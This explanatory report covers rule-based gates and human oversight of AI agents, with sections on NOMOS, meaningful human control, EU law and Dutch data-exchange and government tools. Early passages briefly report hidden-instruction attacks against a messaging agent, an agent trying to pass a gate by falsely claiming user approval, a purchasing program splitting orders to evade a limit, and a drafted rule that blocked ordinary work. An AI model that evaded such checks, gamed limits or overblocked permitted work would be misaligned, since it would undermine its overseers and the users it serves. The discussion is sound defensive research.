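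In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) check an agent's actions against fixed rules. A language model drafts the rules from a written policy, conventional software removes or repairs faulty ones, and a gate blocks any action that breaks a rule. In tests on simulated customer service, the share of the agent's changes to bookings and orders that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a shop. These are a company's measurements of its own software.

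The airline agent made fewer changes with the gate (116 instead of 353), yet it completed its tasks more consistently over repeated trials. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives a reason for this kind of improvement. A forbidden change can corrupt a record without anyone noticing, and the agent can then no longer complete the task. If the gate blocks the change, the agent can try something else.

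The gate accepts facts only from the user's messages and the results of the agent's tools, so an agent cannot get past it by claiming that the user has approved a payment. The form of a rule also determines what happens when a fact is missing. If the supervisor forgets to list zone 7 as closed, the robot will enter it under the rule "do not enter a zone listed as closed" but will stay out under the rule "enter only a zone that someone has confirmed as open today".

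Drafted rules can also block the wrong things. One draft in the shop test prevented the agent from doing anything until it had identified the customer, including looking her up. The conventional checks caught this mistake, but they cannot determine whether a rule that works technically makes sense. In a test with a workplace messaging app, 15 out of 105 attacks that hid instructions in text the agent read got through. Changing one rule stopped all of the attacks, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 57% to 14%.

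Yu and colleagues therefore replay new rules on recordings of the agent working without them. In a trial, a telephone company's policy included an instruction to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model had turned this into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. The replay showed that this rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in sessions the agent had completed successfully.

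## Which decisions stay with people

Testing the telephone company's draft rule on recorded sessions helps only if someone reads the result, knows that customers with overdue bills should receive payment requests, and can change the rule. The concept of meaningful human control provides a way to work out who that person should be, what they need to know and how much time they need.

### Tracking and tracing

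The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, take their definition from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** the system's behaviour and possible effects lead back to at least one person who designs or interacts with it, and who understands both how it works and her own moral responsibility for it.

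Tracking depends on what the system would do if the reasons were different. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare it to the way mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature but not to humidity. Suppose a manager lowers the purchasing program's limit from €10,000 to €5,000 per order because the company might otherwise be unable to pay its staff. If the program then splits a €9,000 order into two orders of €4,500, it complies with the new limit but does not track her reason.

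An autonomous system may have to act on reasons other than those of the person using it. A benefits program, for example, should follow the statute even if the official using it would prefer to be stricter. Somebody therefore has to decide whose reasons count, and people may disagree. Meaningful human control also doesn't make a system good, since an owner with full control may use it for a bad purpose.

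Tracing requires the same person to understand both how the system behaves and their own responsibility for its decisions. Suppose the programmers of a benefits system know that it handles self-employed applicants badly, but assume that officials will correct the mistakes. The officials know that they are responsible for the decisions, but believe the program is reliable. If a self-employed applicant wrongly loses her benefit, it may be unfair to blame either group. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) uses the term "responsibility gap" for a situation in which no moral agent is responsible, and treats avoiding such gaps as the purpose of the concept of meaningful human control.

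### From two conditions to a design

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive four properties that designers can work on. In one of their two scenarios, a hiring program scores job candidates on the words, facial expressions and tone of voice in their recorded video interviews. The employer sets the pass mark, and neither the employer nor the candidates receive an explanation of the scores.

1. **An explicit domain:** the designers state what the system can do and what it ought to do, and the software stays within those limits. For the hiring program, the moral reasons to consider include less discrimination and the candidates' control over how they present themselves.
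2. **Compatible representations:** people and software have matching pictures of the task and of each other's limits. The employer, the candidates and the program need to mean the same thing by "teamwork".
3. **Ability and authority:** a person's ability to control the system is at least as great as her authority over it, and her authority is at least as great as her responsibility.
4. **Explicit links:** a person who makes a morally significant decision knows that she is responsible for it, and an investigator can later find the decisions that led to an outcome.

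A manager who signs off a hiring program's recommendations without assessing the candidates herself has the authority to make the final decision but not the ability. Ability also depends on having enough time. A car that alerts its driver at the last second leaves her unable to steer to safety, even if she has the authority to take over.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want organisations to log all relevant human decisions on design, policy and use, so that the links in the fourth property are visible. A log alone can satisfy only half of this property, because it will record that the manager approved a rejection even if she gave it no thought. She then risks being made a scapegoat, which the third property is meant to prevent.

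The properties are proposed as necessary but not sufficient, with no indication of how much of each is enough. They came from structured brainstorming among specialists from several disciplines, not from tests on working systems.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, starts with the people around the machine and arranges them by how directly they influence it. The user and any remote supervisor are closest. Designers, manufacturers and those who train users come next, along with the surroundings in which the machine operates. Government, regulators and society are furthest away. An organisation that applies the framework works through five tasks:

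1. Identify all the parts of the system, including the institutions around it.
2. Examine who controls the machine directly and whether they are able to.
3. Examine who influences it from further away, for example through design or regulation.
4. For tracing, map the chain of control and check each person's knowledge and the available backups.
5. For tracking, establish whose reasons the machine has to follow and how people can correct it.

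Calvert also distinguishes changes that designers or regulators decide to make to a system from changes that occur as the user and the software learn from experience. Both can improve control, but the second kind can be harder to trace to a human decision. If a manager edits a spending limit, there can be a record of who changed it and when, but a trained program may gradually start to favour another supplier without anyone having decided that it should.

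The framework covers tracing more fully than tracking. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture, because people have to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. They can do part of this work by writing a norm specification, which records some of those reasons in a form that people can test.

### Six points at which a person can act

In a normative multi-agent system, people can intervene before, during and after an act. The times in the table are rough estimates.

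| Decision | What the person must know | Time available | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the norm | Its purpose and whom it affects | Weeks to years | Supplies the reasons | Only if the author knows how software will apply it |
| Choosing its interpretation | The legal text, and how the formal language treats exceptions and missing facts | Days to months | Yes, for cases she foresees | Yes, if she knows she is answerable for the reading |
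| Qualifying a doubtful fact | The evidence, the legal category and what depends on the answer | Minutes to weeks | Yes, for the details of the case | Yes, for that fact |
| Approving an act | What the program is about to do, why, and what could be wrong | Seconds to days, while the program waits | Only if she would refuse a bad proposal | Only if she understands the proposal |
| Overriding or stopping | That something is wrong, and what will happen if the system stops | Often seconds, while the program continues | Yes, for reasons the rules omit | Partly, because the cause usually lies in earlier decisions |
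| Changing the norm afterwards | How past cases turned out, and which other rules depend on this one | Days to years | Yes, for future cases | Yes, for the new version |

None of these decisions is enough on its own. In Alice's case, the legislature had set the bank's duty, and a lawyer and a programmer had chosen how to represent "undue delay", but somebody still had to decide whether this delay was undue.

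If a supervisor does nothing, an order that needs her approval stays unsent, but a robot that she is supposed to stop keeps moving. If a warehouse robot is driving at two metres per second towards a technician four metres away, she has two seconds to notice it, decide and press a button. She is much more likely to protect him by closing the zone before he starts work. The stop button is then a backup. Calvert would count it as redundancy, a principle he adds because the theory of meaningful human control lacked it.

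Stopping can also do harm. If an official halts a benefits program because of one suspicious case, thousands of people may not receive their money that day. She needs to know whether she can stop a single payment and who will process the others.

The applicant makes none of the six decisions, although she may be the first to notice that a fact in her file is wrong. Calvert draws on research into "contestable AI", according to which staff who handle requests for human review need the authority and ability to change decisions. A complaints desk that can only explain the program's answer doesn't meet this standard.

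### Do explicit rules keep people in control?

The main argument for explicit rules is that people can read and change them. A manager can see that the order limit is €5,000, change it to €3,000 and predict which of tomorrow's orders the checker will refuse. If a model has instead learned to keep orders small, she can't read the limit in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). She can retrain the model, but she then has to test it to find out what has changed.

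Sileno and colleagues give another argument, about the goal itself. In their example, a user asks a planning program to catch as many fish as possible with the least effort, and the program proposes fishing with bombs. The user looks further ahead than the program, sees that this would destroy the fishing ground, and adds a constraint.

Ordinary machine learning lacks this second kind of correction. Training adjusts a model's weights to bring its output closer to an expected answer, without testing whether that answer is right. If the examples contain a bias against one group, the model gets better at reproducing it. Sileno and colleagues would add a norm that requires neutrality between groups, and use it to remove or supplement training examples. This is the core of their case for normware, in which norms are used to check a system's goals as well as its actions. Theirs is a position paper,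 and they did not test the design.

These advantages disappear if people approve whatever the machine proposes. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment". The same is true of an official who approves benefit refusals in the same way.

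Even an attentive official can make the results worse. Let e be the share of the program's proposals that are wrong, c the share of those errors she corrects, and w the share of correct proposals that she wrongly changes. If all mistakes are equally serious, her review reduces their number only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a reviewer checks a program's proposals for 120 files in an eight-hour day, which gives her four minutes for each. If 5% of the proposals are wrong, she sees six wrong ones and 114 correct ones. If she corrects half of the errors but wrongly changes 3% of the correct proposals, she removes three mistakes and adds between three and four. Avoiding a net increase in mistakes gets harder as the program improves. If only 1% of the proposals are wrong and she still corrects half of them, she can wrongly change no more than about 0.5% of the correct ones.

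It therefore makes sense to send her only the doubtful cases. If the program is wrong in 30% of the cases it refers to her, and she again corrects half of the errors, her review helps as long as she wrongly changes fewer than about 21% of the correct proposals. An explicit rule makes this easier, because she can be asked to check one uncertain fact, such as whether two people live together, instead of approving the whole decision. She will not see errors that the system does not flag as doubtful, such as the merged record.

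The US delegation also argued that automation can put human judgment into practice. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in its performance. The US defence department's 2012 directive relies heavily on design and testing, but it also requires a weapon to end an engagement or request further human input if it cannot complete the engagement as its operators intended. A purchasing program could follow the same rule and stop when an order falls outside the cases its rules cover.

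**Power of the rule writers.** If people exercise their judgment mainly in advance, control passes to those who write and interpret the rules. Suppose the manager means a limit of €5,000 before tax, but the programmer applies it to the total including 21% tax. The program then refuses every order above €4,132 before tax, so the programmer has made a decision about the company's spending. In a public agency, one such interpretation could replace the judgment of hundreds of officials.

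The programmer can satisfy the tracing condition if she understands the program and knows she is answerable for her interpretation. But she may work for a supplier and regard it as a technical detail. The agency can reduce this risk by having a named lawyer approve each interpretation and recording the approval with the rule. The lawyer must be able to check what she approves, but few lawyers can read formal rules.

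Translating the rules into English makes them readable, but readers may still be unable to get the result they want. *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives* (Dybalova, 2017) tested people's use of such rules in a board game. Teams of two people and two software agents had to surround a tile from four sides. A coordinator, either a person or a software agent, issued norms that told each player where to go. The software used the formal version of the norms, while the people read them as sentences, such as one that told them not to move more than one square at a time and stated the penalty for doing so.

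Twenty people took part in ten trials of eight games. They rated statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree):

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| "I have understood the rules of the game" | 1.36 |
| The penalties seemed fair | 1.88 |
| Human coordinators: able to instruct the team | 1.84 |
| Human coordinators with extra powers: able to ensure the goal | 2.31 |
| Games in which the team reached its goal | 42.5% |

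The participants felt that they understood the rules, yet the teams missed their goal in most games. Coordinators agreed more strongly that they could give instructions than that they could ensure the result. Players complained about penalties caused by conflicts between two norms, and coordinators found their interface confusing at first. Dybalova writes that success improved over time, but the teams reached their goal in 45% of the first four games and 40% of the last four.

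Some of the failures were technical, since norms arrived late and at least one goal was probably unreachable. No team played without norms, so the experiment cannot show whether they helped. The experiment tested how well people direct a team, not how well they spot errors in automated decisions, so its ratings cannot be used to estimate c or w for an official who reviews benefit claims.

Instructing a team does not ensure a result, which fits the most basic objection to the claim. Sileno and colleagues themselves write that norms guide a system's behaviour but "do not and cannot control" it. A rule affects what a program does only if something connects the two, such as a gate or a fine. Sileno and colleagues also expect people to communicate norms through symbols, but they allow the components that follow those norms to work without symbols. People may then be able to read the rule but not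 see how the program arrives at its response.

Explicit rules therefore give people a means of control that they have to maintain. The purchasing manager keeps control if a gate enforces the limit, somebody checks for split orders, and she can find out how the programmer interpreted her instruction. If those arrangements fail, she can still read the limit but may learn little from it about what the program will order.

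### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns part of this into a legal duty. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor how it operates;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
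- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This resembles the match between ability and authority that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask for. Article 14 focuses on oversight during use, so it does not itself require the overseer to know who interpreted the law or to be able to change that interpretation. Calvert argues that meaningful human control should also cover systems outside the Act's high-risk categories.

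The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields, such as recruitment and access to public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

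Some normative systems may fall outside Article 14. According to recital 12, the Act should not cover systems that automatically carry out operations using rules defined solely by people, but it does cover systems that infer from encoded knowledge. People could therefore dispute whether a hand-written rule checker without a trained model counts as AI, although an official can defer to it as easily as to a system that has one.

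## Industry: factories, supply chains and data exchange

Since October 2025, public bodies, companies and research institutes in the Netherlands have been able to exchange data through the Products and Data Exchange (PDX), a platform that checks transactions against formal rules. PDX is part of the Dutch Metropolitan Innovations (DMI) ecosystem, a network for data on cities and mobility that the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure manages. The company Abykys develops and maintains the platform's governance component, which runs on eFLINT.

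Van Binsbergen and colleagues list 11 software systems that use eFLINT, of which only the PDX is in operational service. They place it at about level 8 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Most of the others are laboratory trials (level 3 at most) or demonstrations with stakeholders (level 6 at most).

### What the data exchange checks

Suppose a city wants data on bicycle trips from a company that operates sensors. iSHARE's *DMI* describes the procedure. The company first tells the marketplace and a service provider what data it has. The city then requests the data, and the service provider delivers them, either directly or through the marketplace. The compliance check comes before the platform processes the transaction. iSHARE is a partner in the network and supplies the framework for identifying participants. It reports that over 100 organisations use the PDX, while Geospatial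 World describes DMI as a partnership of over 140. These figures count organisations, not the transactions the checker handles or refuses.

One check concerns purpose limitation, the GDPR's principle that organisations may use personal data only for specified, lawful purposes. According to van Binsbergen and colleagues, the PDX ensures that the controller and the processor agree on such a purpose. The purposes do not match if, for example, the company has released the trips for traffic planning and a processor requests them for advertising.

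Catena-X, the car industry's data network, uses a similar idea. Under its *Data Exchange Governance* (2025), participants exchange data for purposes that the association has defined in advance and linked to a machine-readable schema. Participants can also write their own purposes, but somebody has to interpret these, whereas a program can easily compare two entries from a fixed list.

The PDX also enforces rules of the ecosystem itself. DMI-ecosysteem's *Afsprakenstelsel* (2023), the members' rulebook, obliges them to use the shared facilities for all transactions with each other. Sending the file by e-mail to avoid the checker would therefore break a rule. Some of the other rules suit a program much better than others:

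| Rule in the 2023 version | What a program could check beforehand | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Each member offers every other member €2,500 worth of products, services or data a year free of charge | The catalogue price and earlier free transactions | Whether the price is realistic |
| Members store and process data within the European Economic Area | The location that the member declares | Whether somebody copies the data elsewhere |
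| Recipients use free products only for non-commercial purposes | The purpose that the recipient states | What the recipient does later |
| Members do not harm the interests of the ecosystem | Very little | Whether an act is harmful |

Abykys keeps extending and revising the formal version, so the division between automated and manual checks can change.

Dexes (2026), the company that runs the marketplace, offers members a free consultation on data sharing in a listing there. Users encounter the rules in the listing's access conditions, which refer to the rulebook and include a value of €2,500 and a field for personal data. Dexes promises to check whether applicants meet these conditions.

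According to ACM's *Besluit van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt op de aanvraag van Dexes* (2026), a decision by the Dutch competition and consumer authority, Dexes registers only metadata about participants, offers, transactions and agreements, so the marketplace does not see the data itself. If the sensor company declares that its file contains no personal data, but the file includes cyclists' home addresses, a check based on the metadata will apply the wrong rules.

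A check before delivery also cannot control what happens afterwards. Van Binsbergen and colleagues give the example of retention periods. A recipient may have to delete data after a year, long after the processing that the software controlled has ended, so someone has to find out whether the recipient did so.

The software can block a transaction, but people settle disputes about the rulebook and decide whether a member may stay. Disputes go first to the members' council, where each member has one vote. The council normally decides by simple majority, but the ministry can veto certain decisions, such as removing a member if this would distort the market.

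### The AMdEX architecture

The compliance component in DMI comes from the Amsterdam Data Exchange (AMdEX), an initiative of a university, an internet exchange and three other organisations. *AMdEX Reference Architecture* (van Binsbergen, Oost-Rosengren and colleagues, 2024) describes a general design for such exchanges. The design separates a data plane, where members send and process data, from a control plane, which handles only metadata. The governance plane is the part of the control plane that applies laws and agreements.

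Suppose a toolmaker has an algorithm that predicts when a milling machine will wear out. A factory has the vibration data but does not want to release them. The factory can run the algorithm itself and send the toolmaker only the result. The architecture provides for checks at four points:

1. **Offering:** the factory registers its data along with conditions for their use. A policy reasoner checks those conditions against the law and the members' agreement. If the agreement forbids members to charge for data, the factory cannot demand a fee.
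2. **Clearing:** the toolmaker requests the analysis. The software checks the plan and the preconditions, and asks a manager for permission if the factory requires it.
3. **Processing:** the software checks individual steps before or after the factory carries them out, using the latest version of the rules.
4. **Auditing:** people examine the logs and any outside evidence, such as a report that the toolmaker has used the result for a different purpose. In 2024 this was still manual work.

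Because permission is checked again during processing, the factory's production manager can still withdraw it after clearing. The next step can then fail even though the toolmaker has already paid. The architecture keeps the logs of a failed transaction and lets the parties register a dispute, but somebody else has to decide whether the factory owes a refund.

The reasoner depends on monitors for information about each step, and the members control those monitors. If the factory runs the algorithm on 1,000 records and reports 10,000, the control plane cannot detect the discrepancy. Van Binsbergen, Oost-Rosengren and colleagues suggest certifying members to make this less likely. They also point out that software in the data plane can exert stronger control because it is closer to the data, but the toolmaker would then have to trust software that the factory runs.

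The project included a use case on aircraft maintenance, but the three cases the document describes in detail concern university staff, a rare disease and research data. They show how organisations can share information under rules, but not whether the design suits an assembly line.

### How fast the checks run

Van Binsbergen and colleagues tested the version of the DMI rules that was active on 23 April 2026. It had 1,543 lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines. Abykys provided four test scenarios, and the researchers ran them on the newer interpreter, which uses the solver Clingo, and on the older reference interpreter:

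| Scenario | Newer interpreter | Older interpreter | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest (no statements) | 0.41 s | – | – |
| Second simplest | 0.47 s | 15.5 s | 33 times |
| Second most complex | 1.15 s | 15.4 s | 13 times |
| Most complex (49 statements) | 3.71 s | 19.5 s | 5 times |

Even the empty scenario takes 0.4 seconds, because the interpreter has to load, translate and evaluate the rules before it processes any event. In the most complex scenario, reasoning accounts for 97% of the time. That share includes the time spent writing thousands of lines of output, so a version that printed less might be faster.

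These times are fine for a data request, since somebody who has negotiated access to a dataset can wait four seconds. A single processor core could handle about 970 of the most complex checks an hour, compared with about 185 using the older interpreter.

The checks are far too slow for controlling a machine. A warehouse robot that drives at two metres per second travels 0.8 metres during the shortest check and 7.4 metres during the longest. A safety stop also needs a guaranteed maximum time, but the researchers only measured four particular scenarios. More processor cores would not shorten a single check, since Clingo ran no faster with them in the researchers' other tests when there was only one answer.

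The newer interpreter also cannot yet accept new events during a run or pause to request a missing fact. It reads the rules and the whole scenario at the start, so the surrounding software must either keep track of the current state or resubmit the entire history after each event. On a factory floor with thousands of events a day, resubmitting the history would soon become impractical.

A factory could still use such a checker to approve a work order or a route before the robot leaves, while a simple controller compares each movement with a short list of closed zones. The emergency stop would be separate from both.

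The timings do not show whether the 1,543 lines interpret the rulebook correctly. The software that connects the interpreter to the PDX is not public, so the researchers rely on the developers' assurance that Abykys uses a version very close to the published one.

### Work orders on the factory floor

Software agents in a factory can distribute work using the contract net, a method the computer scientist Reid Smith described in 1980. A coordinator announces a job, the agents that represent the machines bid for it, and the coordinator awards it to one of them. FIPA, a standards organisation for software agents, later published a standard for these messages.

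Suppose a coordinator announces a job of 40 steel brackets, due at 16:00. The job takes three hours on any of three mills:

| Mill | Earliest finish | Relevant norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11:00 | Maintenance after 200 hours of use; the mill has run for 198 | The job would exceed the limit by an hour |
| B | 13:00 | No robot may enter zone 7 before 14:00, and the steel has to cross it | The mill would finish at 17:00, too late |
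| C | 15:00 | None that affects the job | The mill can do the job |

A coordinator that considered only speed would choose Mill A. Under the norms it has to choose Mill C, but it needs to apply them at different points. Mill A's agent has data on how long the mill has run, so it can decide not to bid. Mill B's agent may have no information about zone 7, because a warehouse robot carries the steel. Somebody has to check the route before the coordinator awards the job, or Mill B will stand idle waiting for steel.

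If a hospital urgently orders a part that only Mill C can make, a norm may give the coordinator the power to prioritise that order by withdrawing the brackets from the mill. Withdrawing them ends the mill's task but not the company's duty to the customer who ordered them. A system that stores the task and the duty as one record could lose track of the customer's claim.

The coordinator may then find that no mill can finish the brackets on time without breaking a norm. Running Mill A for one hour beyond its maintenance limit might be harmless, or it might damage the mill and injure someone. A production manager has a deadline to meet, so the maintenance engineer should probably decide whether to allow it.

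A programmer could build this example in JaCaMo, a research platform that combines BDI agents with shared tools and an explicit organisation of roles and norms. But a working model of three mills would not show that the method is worth using in a factory. None of the 11 eFLINT systems controls a machine, so experience with that language does not show this either. A convincing trial would compare output, accidents and wrongly blocked jobs on a real production line with and without the norms, and run long enough to include breakdowns and staff entering the wrong data.

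### The Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace a directive from 2006. Among other things, it covers control systems with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour, which means that the machine's behaviour can change as it learns. If such a system is designed to operate with some autonomy, its manufacturer must ensure that:

- it does not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space;
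- it can record data about safety-related decisions, which have to be kept for a year;
- people can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess the product before it goes on the market. Autonomous mobile machines must also let a supervisor remotely receive information and stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position.

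The limit on movement space requires a boundary that the machine cannot cross, so a norm that a robot could break to avoid a late delivery would not be enough. If zone 7 may become an escape route in a fire, the manufacturer has to plan for this when it defines the space. A separate file of norms could still set stricter limits within that space, such as closing a zone for an afternoon.

Explicit rules are easy to edit, but an edit can have legal consequences. A factory that changes a machine's safety software in a way the manufacturer did not foresee may create a new hazard that requires further protective measures. The change can then count in law as a substantial modification, and the factory takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Factories would therefore be wise to separate the norms that a shift supervisor may change from those that the machine's safety assessment relies on.

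### A supply contract from signature to delivery

The following sale illustrates why Symboleo, the language for contracts, has the stages of a contract built in. A factory orders 500 air filters on these terms:

- The factory must pay a deposit by 1 March.
- The supplier must deliver the filters by 10 March.
- If the deposit is late, the supplier may suspend delivery until the factory pays.
- If delivery is more than three days late, the factory may cancel.

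The contract does not say whether a suspension also postpones the delivery date. A lawyer could read it either way, but a programmer has to choose:

| Date | Event | If 10 March stays fixed | If suspension extends the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The deposit has not arrived | The factory is in violation; the supplier may suspend delivery | The same |
| 3 March | The supplier suspends delivery | The duty to deliver is suspended | The same |
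| 8 March | The factory pays | The duty resumes, due 10 March | The duty resumes, due 15 March |
| 11 March | The filters have not arrived | The supplier is in violation | No violation |
| 14 March | The filters have not arrived | The factory may cancel | No violation |
| 15 March | The filters arrive | Delivery is five days late | Delivery is on time |

Under the fixed deadline, the factory could cancel because of a delay caused by its own late payment. Most people would consider this unfair, and the parties can avoid it if they notice the gap before they sign. According to van Binsbergen and colleagues, Symboleo's developers have added model checking, in which software searches a contract for sequences of events that break a stated condition. Somebody would have to state that condition, for example that the factory can never cancel because of days when the supplier had lawfully suspended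 delivery.

Once the contract is signed, the monitor needs reports of what has happened. The supplier's bank can confirm the deposit, and a scanner at the loading dock can register 25 boxes of 20 filters each. The programmer may decide that 25 scanned boxes count as delivery of 500 filters. If one box is half empty, the monitor will still record that the supplier has done its duty, although the factory is ten filters short.

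Symboleo contracts can also be translated into smart contracts, programs that run on a shared digital ledger and can transfer money automatically. The eFLINT team has experimented with a similar translation but has not completed it. Automatic payment saves the supplier from chasing the factory for the money. It also makes the half-empty box a bigger problem, because the program pays for all 500 filters before anyone has opened the boxes. The factory could reduce this risk by having the scan start a short inspection period, with payment at the end unless an employee reports a fault.

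## Public administration: permits, benefits and taxes

Someone who needs a benefit usually has to deal with one agency, under rules set by a legislature or municipality, whereas a factory can negotiate a supply contract or buy from another supplier. Explicit norms suit public administration because the rules are already written down, many cases are alike and both sides have duties. Applicants must provide information, and officials must decide, often within a fixed period.

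Verheijen (2024), in *Automating Compliance in Government Organisations using eFLINT*, interviewed seven people from four organisations and found a common pattern. A request comes in, an official decides based on the information gathered, and the applicant learns the result. The details varied far more, as one participant dealt only with allowance requests, while others had hundreds of processes with slightly different steps.

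Discretion makes agencies a hard setting for these systems too. Dutch administrative law requires an agency to depart from its own policy rules if, in special circumstances, following them would harm someone disproportionately. Nobody can list all those circumstances in advance. The law also changes while cases are open, and staff may not keep up. One of Verheijen's participants said that colleagues knew too little about the relevant norms, which led to mistakes and late decisions.

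### A case file built from rules

*Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (Steketee, Verheijen and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes a prototype that uses eFLINT to guide officials through a case. Its example is remission of municipal taxes, which releases people with little money from paying them. The rules are based on Amsterdam's.

The official enters facts such as the applicant's income, age and marital status. Buttons next to the case details represent actions, such as sending an approval letter. Under the rules, sending this letter counts as granting the remission, so pressing the button has a legal effect. The button is dark blue if the applicant's income is within the limit and red if it is not. An official who presses a red button has to confirm the choice, and the tool then records a violation.

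This is more flexible than a locked button, but the record can be misleading. Suppose the limit is €1,574 and an applicant earns €1,600 but has very high medical costs. If the law allows an exception for hardship and the official grants the remission, the decision is lawful, yet the tool records a violation. A programmer could prevent this by adding hardship as a fact that an official has to decide and making it an alternative ground for remission.

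The tool builds its tax remission screen by querying the eFLINT reasoner, the component that applies the rules, for acts and facts. If a programmer adds the act of sending a letter, a new button appears. A numerical fact gets a number box, and a yes-or-no fact gets three options, including "unknown", because information often arrives in batches. Raising the income limit can turn a red button blue. With a different set of rules, the same tool could handle permits.

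Van Binsbergen and colleagues describe a system that can inform citizens of a duty to supply information and officials of a duty to decide, but the prototype has screens only for officials. It also cannot yet connect users' roles to the norms, so it cannot enforce a rule that two people must approve a decision.

Another gap in the example is that an application creates a duty to process it, but the rules don't state when the official violates that duty. An applicant could wait a year without the tool reporting that the municipality is late. A programmer could easily add the deadline, which the officials in Verheijen's interviews also wanted to see.

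### When the law changes during a case

The prototype stores each case with a reference to the version of the rules under which it started. New cases use the latest version. Suppose the income limit for remission rises from €1,574 to €1,650 on 1 January. Someone who earns €1,600 applies on 20 December, and an official decides on 10 January. The official may grant the remission under the new rules but not under the old ones.

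The correct version depends on the law that introduced the change. That law may base the choice on the date of the application, the date of the decision or the tax year concerned. The tool keeps the old version for open cases, so it applies one of these criteria by default.

In *Guidelines for NMAS Applied to Calculemus-FLINT*, van Doesburg and van Engers (2020) attach dates of validity to both norms and their legal sources. A program can then find the rules that applied on a given day, although a lawyer still has to decide which date is relevant.

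Changing a numerical limit in the rules for an open case is technically easy and doesn't break the tool, but renaming a fact can make the stored case unusable. The tool has no solution for this problem. Steketee and colleagues compare what is missing to a database migration, which converts old records to a new format.

Conversion may also require information that the agency does not have. Suppose the new law replaces the question about marital status with one about whether the applicant shares a household. An unmarried applicant may live alone or with a partner, so no program can derive household status from marital status. The agency has to contact the applicant, who may need more time to reply.

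The agency also needs to keep the old rules for closed cases, because an applicant can object to a decision and a court may later reject the agency's interpretation of the law. The agency then needs the original facts and the version of the rules it applied, so that it can find everyone affected and recalculate their entitlements.

### What happened when officials tried it

Verheijen tested an earlier version of the tool for a master's thesis, using Utrecht's individual income allowance as the example. This is a payment for people who have had a low income for a long time. She analysed the interviews by theme and designed an interface. Another developer built the prototype from her design, and Verheijen checked it for likely problems by working through the tasks herself. Six of the seven interviewees then tried to complete four tasks while thinking aloud.

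| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Create a case for a single parent in Utrecht | Some users could not find the field for the client's name or left out the decision deadline |
| Find out whether a case contains a violation | Users saw a warning sign but were unsure what it meant |
| Record that the child no longer lives at home | All succeeded, but some did not notice that the permitted acts had changed |
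| Carry out the act with the nearest deadline | All succeeded, but nobody used the list of open actions designed for this |

In the first task, one user learned that the applicant lived in Utrecht, but the form had a question about registration with the municipality. The user pointed out that living in a city does not prove registration there and chose "unknown", after which the tool allowed no further acts. The user had qualified the facts carefully, yet the test could continue only after the researcher asked for a different answer.

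The warning sign caused trouble because the prototype did not explain it. Verheijen's design required officials to give a reason before carrying out a forbidden act, but the version they tested did not even warn them beforehand. The later version asks for confirmation, though Steketee and colleagues acknowledge that its explanations are not always understandable.

All six users considered the prototype a step in the right direction, but only a few saw a use for that version in their work. Some of their organisations had already automated much of the process. Others were more interested in simulating a change in the law than in help with individual cases.

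The study is useful mainly for improving the interface. It did not compare the tool with existing software or measure whether officials made faster or more accurate decisions. Five of the seven participants already knew something about eFLINT, and no applicants took part. A larger trial would need experienced officials, newcomers, and difficult cases for which lawyers had already agreed on the correct outcomes.

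### From legal analysis to tax calculations

Researchers have also used Calculemus-FLINT, the method of filling frames with legal text, to examine existing rules without building a case system. Van Doesburg and van Engers report its use in deriving the Dutch immigration service's tasks from the Aliens Act. Writing down each action and its conditions can show which tasks belong to the service and which decisions another body must make first.

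They also cite its use in a dispute about the Dutch tax administration's policy on objections withdrawn by telephone. Dutch law allows people to withdraw an objection in writing, or orally during a hearing, so the outcome may depend on whether a telephone call counts as a hearing. A frame can show this question, but a lawyer has to answer it. These were analyses of law and policy, and van Doesburg and van Engers do not report how many decisions officials made with them.

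In another experiment, experts at ICTU, an IT organisation within the Dutch government, used an editor for FLINT and eFLINT. Van Binsbergen and colleagues consider the languages useful for recording interpretations, but found that keeping the two languages separate made it hard for lawyers and programmers to work together.

Tax authorities already use formal rules on a much larger scale, mostly for calculations. The Dutch tax administration developed the rule language RegelSpraak to keep up with frequent changes in tax law. A 2020 article in the Dutch journal *RegelMaat* described it as a bridge between legislation and IT. Its rules resemble ordinary Dutch, so staff can read them without learning a programming language, and the administration's ALEF software generates programs from them. Van Binsbergen and colleagues say RegelSpraak is used to formalise parts of Dutch tax law, but do not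 give a number of assessments.

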